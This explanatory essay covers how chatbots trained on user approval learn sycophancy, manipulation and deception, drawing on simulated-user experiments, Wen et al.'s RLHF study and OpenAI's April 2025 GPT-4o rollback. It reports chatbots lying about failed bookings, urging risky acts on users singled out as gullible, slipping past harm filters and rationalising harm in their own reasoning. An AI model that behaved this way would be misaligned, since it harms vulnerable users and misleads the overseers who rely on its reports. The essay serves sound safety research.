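Each rating was an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the second model gave each one. If it gave a 60% probability to an 8 and 40% to a 7, the reply scored 7.6. Real users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally, and language models were very bad at following instructions to do the same, so the researchers derived the clicks from these scores. Out of every 160 conversations, ten received a thumbs-up and ten a thumbs-down.

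The researchers updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only single replies marked good or bad, so it suits feedback clicks better than a method that needs pairs of replies. A simpler method that trained only on the best conversations gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

Ranking the conversations probably made gaming easier to learn. A conversation got a thumbs-up if it scored higher than most others in its round, even if the user was only mildly pleased. At first nearly all the replies were responsible, so those that got a thumbs-up may have been only slightly more indulgent than the rest. The next round then began with a slightly more indulgent chatbot, and repeating this could lead to advice that the original model would almost never have given. Williams and colleagues were surprised that harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, since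 new behavior could arise in their method only through random variation in the replies.

### What the chatbot learned in each setting

In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as gambling, smoking or anger and wanted support for something they would have been better off avoiding. The rating model's instructions stated this directly, for example that users in one group "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was considering taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called her plan clever, described the theft as borrowing and told her it was proud of her.

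The political setting worked in much the same way. Each user was liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right, and asked a question that looked neutral but hinted at their views. The rating model's instructions stated that the user would prefer replies in line with their ideology. Llama often agreed with users even before training. After training, it agreed with the most extreme of them and answered one question about political violence by praising Stalin.

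In the booking setting, a user asked for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or an event ticket. The chatbot tried to book it with a software tool, which always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users disliked errors, so honest replies tended to get poor ratings. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to suggest that the user might not want it after all, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened. These tactics were easier for it to discover because its instructions mentioned that users wouldn't know about an error unless the chatbot told them. The lies broke another explicit instruction, which was to give no ticket details that hadn't come from a successful search.

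The advice setting had two turns. A user unsure about a risky act, such as skipping medication or trying online gambling, asked what to do. GPT-4o-mini estimated from the chatbot's reply how likely the user was to go ahead, and the simulation then randomly selected the outcome with that probability. Users who went ahead reported that it had felt good, and they tended to rate the chatbot's next reply more highly.

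A hypothetical example shows why this rewards encouragement. Suppose a cautious reply and an encouraging one both earn a 7 in the first turn. Users go ahead 20% of the time after the cautious reply and 80% of the time after the encouraging one. In the second turn, users who went ahead give a 9 and those who didn't give a 6. The second rating averages 6.6 after the cautious reply and 8.4 after the encouraging one, so the whole conversations average 6.8 and 7.7. Training will favor the encouraging reply by almost a point, even though users rated both first replies equally.

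Llama's advice was sometimes poor even before training. During training it learned to leave out the drawbacks of risky acts, and far more users went ahead with them. One user with a transplanted organ asked whether it was safe to skip a day's dose of their anti-rejection drug. Llama told the user to trust their gut, and replied with delight when the user reported skipping the dose.

GPT-4o-mini graded the replies for harm or deception, except in the advice setting, where the researchers counted how often users took the risky action. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll reports that harm increased significantly in all four settings. Some of the behavior also carried over between settings. For example, the model trained to give advice consistently lied about bookings, although it had not been trained on booking tasks.

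### Which settings involve a changed rater

The four settings reward the chatbot for quite different things, and only two of them depend on changing the rater.

| Setting | How the reply earns approval | Change in the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | It endorses what the user already wants to do | None needed |
| Politics | It repeats what the user already thinks | None needed |
| Booking | It hides the failed booking | A false belief, if the chatbot lies |
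| Advice | It leads the user to an act that feels good | A decision, then a better mood |

In the therapy and politics cases, users already have a taste for agreement. It is written into the rating model's instructions before the conversation starts, so the chatbot can't change it. Williams and colleagues point out that the gameable therapy users rate consistently, even though many of their profiles describe them as gullible. They reward only endorsement of the harmful act they were already leaning towards. This is still causal Goodhart, as in the earlier case of a chatbot that learns to add praise for raters who already like praise.

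When the chatbot lies about a booking, it changes the rater, because the user comes to believe that a table is waiting and rates the reply on that basis. It is less clear whether leaving out the error changes the rater, because the user presumably assumed from the start that the booking would work and still assumes it. Talking the user out of the trip changes what the user wants, and it earns approval mainly because a user with second thoughts has no reason to ask whether the booking succeeded.

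The advice setting comes closest to a full induced change. The reply affects what the user does, the act affects how the user feels, and the feeling raises the next rating. However, the researchers built most of that chain into the simulation. They decided that risky acts would make the user feel good, and they told the rating model that the user was emotional and would rate replies by how they felt. The experiment tests whether the trained model learns the one remaining link, from the reply to the act, and it does.

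Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction when they explain why they don't call the behavior "feedback tampering", Everitt and colleagues' term. To them, tampering suggests a deeper and more lasting effect, such as a change in someone's preferences or values. They find it more natural to say that their chatbot exploits flaws in how users rate, although they accept that the mathematics of influenceable reward functions would also allow calling it tampering.

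None of the settings tests whether praise raises ratings by improving people's opinion of themselves. The harmful therapy replies contain plenty of praise, but the users were instructed to seek support for a decision, so the praise may have added little to the ratings. A language model that plays a user also has no self-image for praise to improve. It can only predict how a person would react, and its predictions may be wrong.

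### How training singles out a small minority

In the results so far, every user was gameable. The researchers consider this reasonable for bookings, where nobody can see a hidden error, but unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rate a hard truth above encouragement they knew was bad for them. They therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Gameable users rewarded support for the harmful act, and the others rewarded advice against it. Each conversation began with stored notes that described gameable users as dependent on the chatbot or easily convinced, and the others as independent.

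Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to behave harmfully toward them. According to Carroll, it behaved appropriately with the other 98%, or much as it had before training. The researchers gave this chatbot two almost identical profiles of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouted at his staff and his wife and wanted to stop. When the profile described him as receptive to feedback, the chatbot praised his courage and offered to look for the causes of his anger. When it described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible, the chatbot told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should shout more often.

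This is what one should expect from a system that maximizes reward. Suppose that encouraging a harmful act earns a 9 from gameable users and a 2 from everyone else, while good advice earns a 3 and an 8. With 2% of users gameable, the average ratings are:

| Policy | Calculation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 | 2.14 |
| Advise everyone well | 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 8 | 7.90 |
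| Encourage only gameable users | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 | 8.02 |

The third policy earns the highest average rating no matter how small the gameable group is, as long as the chatbot can recognize its members. It beats good advice for everyone by only 0.12 points, which a developer watching the average might not notice. But training responds to individual conversations, where the difference between a 3 and a 9 is large.

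With these numbers, a wrong guess loses as much as a right one gains, so encouragement is worthwhile on average only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, any sign that is more common among them is enough. If 2% are, the sign has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. Few facts about real people would meet that threshold. A note that the user treats the chatbot's word as absolute truth probably would, because the researchers had such notes written only for gameable users.

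The threshold falls if the other users don't mind the behavior much. Suppose they rated encouragement a 7, one point less than good advice. A sign about eight times as common among gameable users as among the others would be enough. Mild flattery is closer to this case than advice to shout at one's family is, since most people would probably overlook a little undeserved praise. A chatbot may therefore learn to flatter fairly widely when it can't tell its users apart, and limit more extreme behavior to users it can identify as gameable.

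Follow-up experiments, in which half of the users were gameable, used weaker or stranger signs of which users those were. In one, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to tell them apart by color. It learned faster than it had from the notes about gullibility, perhaps because safety training makes a model more careful with users described as gullible. In another, the chatbot had no notes, but the users' opening messages differed in fairly obvious ways, and it again learned quickly.

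The model made more mistakes when the opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, and it had to rely on the users' second messages to tell the groups apart. In these two experiments, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of conversations with the others. The highest possible figure was about 90%, because the grader counted some milder encouragement, such as support for overeating, as harmful only if the grader also saw that the user was gullible.

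The study does not test the most worrying case, in which gameable users are rare and the signs that identify them are hard to spot. The 2% result came from explicit notes, while the experiments with subtle signs used an even split of gameable and other users. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome will depend on how easily a model can identify gameable users and on how many there are.

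Paid annotators are harder to target in this way because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A product that stores notes about its users lacks this protection. The profiles in the experiment on 14 models described earlier increased inappropriate agreement without further training, and training on users' ratings could teach a model which profiles to respond to.

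### Safety data, filters and standard tests

A company would not normally train on approval alone, so the researchers tried two safeguards. One was to mix in safety data from HH-RLHF and another public dataset throughout training. This helped little, even when the safety data made up 75% of the training data. One reason may be that general examples of harmless conversation don't counteract a reward for encouraging a particular kind of user in a particular situation.

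The other safeguard was a filter in which GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before each update and removed any it judged harmful. The team tried four versions, including one with a long list of principles and one that turned the rejected conversations into examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and none solved the problem.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival and wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. With the filter in place, the trained chatbot agreed that they could be, and suggested starting with a shorter film or a trailer. The user would soon have discovered an invented booking, but might never notice being discouraged from making one. Carroll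 compares the process to a game of "whack a mole", in which each new detector leads to a subtler form of manipulation because the reward for manipulation remains.

The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In booking and advice, it missed much of the subtle steering, even though its instructions for booking explained that users couldn't see the errors and gave hiding an error as an example of deception. In therapy and politics, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful, apparently because it generalized from borderline cases that the filter let through. If training repeatedly favors the more indulgent of two acceptable replies, a model can learn that indulgence is rewarded and go further than any example it was trained on.

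GPT-4o-mini both filtered the conversations and graded the results. A chatbot that learns to get past the filter may also get past the grader, so the remaining harm could be greater than the study measured.

Standard safety tests gave little warning. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests and one toxicity test on the trained models. The first sycophancy test measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests or rejects an answer. The second measures how much its feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics depends on whether the user likes the work or wrote it. The toxicity score is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

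| Model | Quiz answers | Feedback on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with HH-RLHF data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Some models scored worse than the original on these tests. Two of the scores rose by half when all therapy users were gameable, and the quiz score rose by almost two thirds after political training. But the model that had learned to target 2% of its users and the model trained to give reckless advice both scored slightly better than the original. The model trained with HH-RLHF data beat the original on all three tests and had the best quiz and toxicity scores of any model. A company that relied on these tests would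 have concluded that the safeguard worked, although the extra data had not reduced the model's harmful behavior in therapy conversations.

No version of the training raised scores on the feedback test, the one most relevant to flattery. The test questions don't include notes about a gullible user, so they give a model that has learned to respond to such notes no cue to change its behavior. Tests that included them might well reveal the problem, but a tester would first have to guess which details the model had learned to respond to, such as a favorite color in one experiment.

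### How the chatbot explained its advice

In an earlier version of the study, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also tested whether a trained therapy chatbot would recognize the harm in its advice if it wrote out its reasoning before replying, which it had not been trained to do. The chatbot almost never recognized the harm. Its reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and often included an explicit plan to play down the risks.

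To make such a justification as difficult as possible, the researchers invented a user who had never taken methamphetamine and was reluctant to try it. According to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill him painfully, and he was dependent on the chatbot's guidance. The chatbot recommended the drug in 19 of 20 replies. In its reasoning, it sometimes dismissed the doctors' view and sometimes misread the notes, claiming that he would die without the drug. The remaining reply was the only case in the whole analysis where written reasoning led the chatbot to advise against the harmful act.

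Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning), by analogy with people who build elaborate arguments for what they already want to do. They suggest the chatbot may have absorbed the excuses it learned to give users and begun repeating them in its own notes.

In rare cases these notes mentioned exploiting a user's vulnerabilities, but they don't prove that the chatbot planned to manipulate people, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Some of the elaborate arguments may also be a product of the prompt, which asked the chatbot to justify its goals, and then to justify the justification, until it reached the root of its motivation. The team chose this rather extreme wording because milder prompts had produced vague answers. The notes still suggest that a developer can't count on a model's own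 explanations to expose feedback gaming.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

The obvious weakness is that the users are language models instructed what to like. It is unsurprising that a chatbot trained on the approval of users who want encouragement to gamble learns to encourage gambling. Williams and colleagues reply that the ratings need only be realistic for a small minority of users, since the chatbot will learn to identify them during training. They expect such people to exist because some users like to have their views confirmed, some judge a reply before its consequences are known, and none can see everything a chatbot does. Repeatedly releasing a chatbot like this one to real people would have been expensive and perhaps unethical.

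The reply is persuasive that feedback gaming can happen, but less helpful about how much to expect, because real ratings are sparser and more varied. In the heart-emoji experiment described earlier, the researchers assembled about 100,000 conversations with hearts. If 2% had come from gameable users, there would have been about 2,000 examples to learn from, spread over everything people discuss with a chatbot, whereas the simulated therapy users brought only twelve kinds of problem. However, a large company can collect far more than 100,000 reactions.

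The researchers also write that the best-known real cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something dangerous occurred on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimize for user feedback. That fits their account, but these platforms offer companionship, so they may attract more vulnerable users than an ordinary assistant does, regardless of training.

Telling the chatbot that a user was gullible could be seen as encouraging it to exploit them. The experiment with favorite colors largely addresses this concern, because liking red is not a weakness and the chatbot still learned to use that preference. The hint in the booking instructions is harder to dismiss, because the researchers did not report a version of the experiment without it.

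Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, especially the booking tool that never works and the risky acts that always turn out to be pleasant. A real chatbot might learn which users were likely to enjoy a risky act, at least at first, and encourage only them. In the 2025 version of the paper, the researchers add that this would depend on how predictable people's experiences are and what the chatbot knows about them, and that only experiments in real use could establish whether such behavior occurs there and how often.

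The models are small and date from 2024. Harmful behavior also increased in all three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 that the team tried, the largest with 27 billion parameters, although the team tuned the training less carefully for those models. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. A more capable model would probably be better at working out which users will reward which behavior, but its safety training might also be harder to undo. The experiments with small models don't show which effect would be larger.

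The study also provides no evidence about slow changes in a user's beliefs or self-image, such as a café owner's growing confidence over weeks of praise. In theory, a system that plans many steps ahead has more reason to change its users gradually. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the chatbot was not significantly more harmful than with one or two turns.

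### Evidence from human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a milder form of feedback gaming with real people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train models on human preferences. When a task is difficult, evaluators can't catch every mistake, so a model may earn more reward by making wrong answers look right. Earlier researchers had shown something similar with brittle rewards designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues tested whether it also happens under ordinary training.

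The researchers had people judge the models' answers to factual and programming questions before and after RLHF, then checked whether those judgments were correct. In about 150 hours of human evaluation, they found that RLHF had made the models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right, even with widely accepted reward signals. They also surveyed the evaluators to find out how the models had misled them.

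An invented example illustrates such a comparison. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training. Before training, evaluators approve 55 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, or 65 in total. After training, they approve 58 of the right answers and 22 of the wrong ones, or 80 in total. A developer who sees only approvals will think the model has improved a good deal, although its accuracy hasn't changed. The evaluators have become less accurate, with their correct verdicts falling from 85 to 76.

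This result is better evidence of an induced change than the simulated therapy sessions provide. An evaluator who accepts a wrong answer has formed a false belief because of what the model wrote, and approves the answer for that reason. Factual and programming questions also have correct answers that don't depend on taste, which avoids a difficulty with the experiments on advice and opinions. But the evaluator's false belief is about the answer rather than about themselves. The result shows that training can favor replies that mislead people about the quality of the work, which is a different way to win approval from making people feel clever or admired.

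Williams and colleagues regard these results as a conservative estimate of what would happen with ordinary users, because a model can't adapt its tricks to an annotator it has no information about. That seems right for advice about people's own lives. It is less certain for programming, because a user can run the code and discover the mistake, while an annotator may have to judge the code by reading it. The café owner is in a worse position than either of them, because the conversation contains a lot of personal information and the owner can't test the plan before rating it.

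## Training on real users' reactions: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the simulations just described, researchers decided what the users liked. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from real ChatGPT users. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. OpenAI later explained what it thought had gone wrong, but didn't publish the measurements needed to show whether the clicks caused the flattery or the flattery changed the people who clicked. Experiments at Meta and at Chai Research, which runs a chat app, show more clearly how training on users' reactions can change a chatbot.

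### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as they intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

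Users had been posting examples all weekend. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the chatbot answered that it "has potential". CNN (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped taking their medication and gone through a spiritual awakening. ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you." Another user claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley by sacrificing three cows and two cats. ChatGPT said this wasn't wrong and only showed what the user valued.

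These examples come from users' own screenshots and accounts. Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case. Some people were also baiting the chatbot with absurd questions, so the examples show what the model could write but not how often it did so. However, OpenAI confirmed the general pattern and said that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

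### How approval entered the training

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin". Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry and had no easy fix. OpenAI published a longer post on May 2.

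According to the second post, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, improvements to memory and fresher data. One change was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers this signal useful in many cases, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company added that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. Memory may also have contributed.

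Each of these changes had looked beneficial on its own. An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary reward has a weight of 1 and scores a flattering reply one point below a frank one. The new thumbs reward scores the flattering reply two points above the frank one, but its weight is only 0.3. Another change in the same update cuts the primary reward's weight from 1 to 0.5.

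| Version of the training | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Total advantage of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Thumbs reward added | −1.0 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Primary reward weakened | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Both changes | −0.5 | +0.6 | +0.1 |

In this example, training favors flattery only when the developer makes both changes; after either one alone, frank replies still win. Removing either change would have prevented the problem, so it makes little sense to assign the thumbs reward a share of the blame. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before combining them, and here the separate tests would have found nothing wrong. The real weights could have been quite different. Neither post gives them or explains what the primary reward measured.

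Later reporting puts more of the blame on user approval. In a *New York Times* investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that teams at the company examined the update and found that the training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. This is compatible with OpenAI's account but leaves out most of its hedges.

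GPT-4o's training also used forms of approval other than clicks. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which summarizes reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, describes millions of comparisons in which users chose between two slightly different answers to their question. OpenAI used these choices to train updates to the model.

GPT-4o was already sycophantic before the April update. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. After the April release, Altman complained that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic, as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reports. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these updates included the late-March version, known inside the company as GG, which OpenAI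 restored. OpenAI chose GG over earlier versions because it was better at mathematics, science and coding.

The reward added in April therefore can't explain all of GPT-4o's sycophancy. At most it explains why the April version was more sycophantic than GG, and the two differed in several other ways. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback may also have contributed to GG's sycophancy, since OpenAI's first post describes it as a normal part of how the company shapes its models.

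### Why the company released it

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests of skills and behavior, checks for safety, has experienced staff talk to the model, and conducts a live test with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though the company also checked replies about subjects such as suicide and health. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the live test seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. Despite these impressions, OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

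Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had narrowed many candidate versions of GPT-4o down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In the live test, users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for the chatbot's tone, thought that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and that it validated users in over-the-top language.

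The two accounts differ on whether staff had identified sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged it in the hands-on testing, where some experts were more worried about changes in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. These statements could both be true if the team's concern never entered the formal test results, and OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. If no one had identified the problem, the company needed better tests, but if a team had, the company also needed to give that team's judgment more weight against the approval figures.

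OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn thumbs-ups, then judged it in the live test partly by how many thumbs-ups it earned. A good result confirmed that the training had worked as designed, but it couldn't show that people were getting better help, and testing with more users would not have fixed this. The test's other measures, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, also depended on what users liked. If flattery raises all three measures, the consistent results will give the company false confidence.

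A live test can also favor a version that flatters for reasons unrelated to its reward. OpenAI has not published the results for the versions that lost, so outsiders can't tell how much of HH's sycophancy came from training on clicks and how much from choosing the most popular candidate.

### Meta's measured effect of one extra reward

To isolate the effect of the clicks, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without the thumbs reward and compare the two versions. It reported no such comparison in either of its posts. Han and colleagues did make one at Meta for the heart emoji, using the three models described earlier, which differed only in the weight that training gave to predicted hearts. Increasing that weight brought more hearts, but it also lowered helpfulness scores and led to unnecessary goodbyes.

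Their figures also show one way a new reward can weaken an old one. All three models had a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The weight for hearts was 0 in the first, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Helpfulness's share of the total weight therefore fell from 70% to 64% and then to 54%, even though its own weight stayed the same. Han and colleagues attribute the drop in helpfulness to dividing a limited amount of optimization among more aims. OpenAI's primary reward may have lost influence for the same reason, though the company doesn't say so.

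Training on hearts also conflicted with safety. Users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing a request, so the model that predicted hearts sometimes penalized correct refusals. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of its training data, with little success, and relied instead on the separate safety reward, which did not fully compensate. The rate of safety violations rose from 11.4% to 12.8% with the moderate weight on hearts and to 12.7% with the heavier one.

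The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. The two models trained on hearts also ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the first model. Replies the predictor scored highly tended to be emotional and empathetic, and one told the user to "Keep shining your light!" The predictor was poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones, and the researchers thought it was probably useful only for improving tone.

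A café owner who consulted such a model might get a warmer reply but be less likely to be asked the important question of how often customers would return. Still, a warm reply can be frank, and Han and colleagues measured the models' tone, not whether they agreed more often with users who were wrong. Their experiment is good evidence that training on users' reactions can make a chatbot more effusive, but weaker evidence that it makes the chatbot more sycophantic.

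The gains in approval were small in absolute terms. A million prompts produced about 1,000 hearts with the first model, 1,097 with the second and 1,280 with the third. The researchers' 95% confidence interval for the second model's increase is 0.7% to 18.7%. This interval is probably too narrow, because they treated every prompt as independent although the same person may have sent many. Detecting changes of this size requires a great many users, which the largest companies have.

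Han and colleagues also suggest using predicted hearts to decide which models to release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to earn hearts, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. That correlation might not hold for models trained to earn them. The researchers recommend combining this check with others for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because on its own it mainly captures positive tone. Using it would also mean that approval influenced both training and release, as it did at OpenAI.

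### Chai Research and the length of conversations

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, relied mostly on what users did rather than what they said they liked. The researchers trained a reward model on records of past conversations from Chai's app, which offers characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. One version of the data counted a reply as a success if the user went on talking after it, and another counted it as a success unless the user asked for a different reply.

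They used this reward for best-of-N sampling, described earlier, with four replies to each message, and not to train the chatbot itself. The chatbot ran on a six-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on novels and other literature. The sampling made conversations up to 70% longer. Using the reward model to choose among 16 replies instead of four added almost 14% to their length, but also made each reply more expensive to produce.

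In one test, the researchers gave separate groups of new users different reward models for thirty days and compared them with a group that had none:

| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether the user would keep talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in returning users. Someone who wanted users to return and used conversation length as a proxy would have picked the least effective of the three. Length also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes. When the researchers delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

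Chai also asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and one that predicted at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. A model that predicted four stars had no clear effect (1.2%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points). About 84% of ratings were four stars, so a top rating carried little information, whereas a low one was rare and probably meant something had annoyed the user. OpenAI's remark about thumbs-down clicks fits this pattern, so complaints may be a more reliable guide to quality than praise.

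None of these metrics measures whether the conversations benefited users. Chai said it aimed to be engaging and entertaining, so the experiment succeeded by its own standard, and the user may have wanted a longer conversation with a fictional detective. The results matter for an assistant like ChatGPT because HH did well on daily return, among other measures. At Chai, a small reward model raised a similar measure by almost a third without teaching the chatbot to write anything new.

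### Whether the update changed its raters

If OpenAI's assessment is right, the April update probably fits Garrabrant's definition of causal Goodhart. Training raised approval by adding agreement and praise, which OpenAI concluded were not what users needed. The company published no direct measure of how much the model helped people, so this classification rests on OpenAI's own judgment and on the replies that users shared.

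An existing taste for agreement among users would be enough to explain everything OpenAI has published about the update, whether or not the model also changed the people who rated it. If users already liked praise, the new reward would have taught the model to give more of it, and the people in the live test would have enjoyed the result. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a similar explanation when they write that users liked flattery too much.

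Some features of the case, including OpenAI's description of the replies, do point towards induced change. A user who complains about a colleague and is told they are right to be furious may become angrier, and may also feel grateful to the chatbot for agreeing. In one screenshot Gerken describes, ChatGPT praises a user for being angry at someone who had asked for directions. In another, described by Fortune, it encourages a user who felt like both a god and a prophet by saying that they were "stepping into something very big". Unlike simple agreement about a fact, such replies address how users feel and who they think they are. Gerd Gigerenzer, a former director at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, told CNN that flattery from chatbots could mislead people about their own intelligence.

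OpenAI described the replies but not their effects. No one measured whether users were angrier afterwards, and people who are already furious may prefer a reply that agrees with them.

Users in the live test liked the model, but within days of the release ChatGPT's most vocal users hated it. This quick change also suggests that the praise created a passing good mood rather than satisfying a lasting taste for praise. The mood might have faded quickly, especially if compliments became less enjoyable with repetition. People may also have started to see the praise as insincere. María Victoria Carro, who directs research at an AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, told CNN that sycophancy reduces trust when it is too obvious.

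However, the users who complained may not have been the ones who had approved. ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week. If only 1% of them disliked the update, those five million people could easily have filled social media with complaints while the other 99% kept clicking thumbs-up.

Many critics were also judging screenshots of someone else's conversation, whereas users in the live test rated replies to their own messages. Like the comparison with an uninvolved rater described earlier, this one can't distinguish a changed self-image from an existing taste for being praised. The screenshots were also among the most absurd that people could find, while the live test covered ordinary conversations.

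OpenAI could narrow down these explanations with data it probably has. If the same users gave fewer thumbs-ups on the third day than on the first, the appeal of the praise was wearing off, or people had learned to recognize it as flattery. If their ratings stayed high while the complaints spread, the complaints mostly came from other people. The company says it monitored user feedback over that weekend but has not said how the ratings changed.

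The experiments at Meta and Chai don't help with this question, because both companies recorded what users did without asking how they felt. At Chai, the advantage in returning users kept growing over the thirty days. That could mean people were forming a habit, or equally that those who disliked the ordinary chatbot continued to leave it.

### What OpenAI promised and what became of GPT-4o

In its first post, OpenAI promised to revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said it would steer models away from sycophancy through training and the system prompt, let more users test models before release, and offer a choice of personalities. In the second post, it promised to treat problems of behavior and personality as reasons to block a release, even when live tests looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and said it would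 explain even subtle updates to users and consider an extra testing phase with volunteers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that some experts were astounded that OpenAI didn't already have such tests, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The promise to let expert judgment block a release addresses the decision that went wrong in April. The promise about long-term satisfaction is harder to assess. Measuring satisfaction later would reduce the influence of a passing good mood, but satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a user who depends on a flattering chatbot may be very satisfied with it after several months.

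GPT-4o remained the default model until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI claims that GPT-5 cut sycophantic replies by more than two thirds compared with earlier versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*. Some users found the new model cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. When it launched GPT-5, OpenAI also tried to retire GPT-4o, following reports of psychotic episodes among users, but after strong protests it quickly restored the model for paying subscribers.

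The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people liked the model, because after August only paying subscribers could select it. Officials had also said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm, according to The Decoder's summary of the *Wall Street Journal* report. Business, enterprise and education customers could use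 GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to an OpenAI help page.

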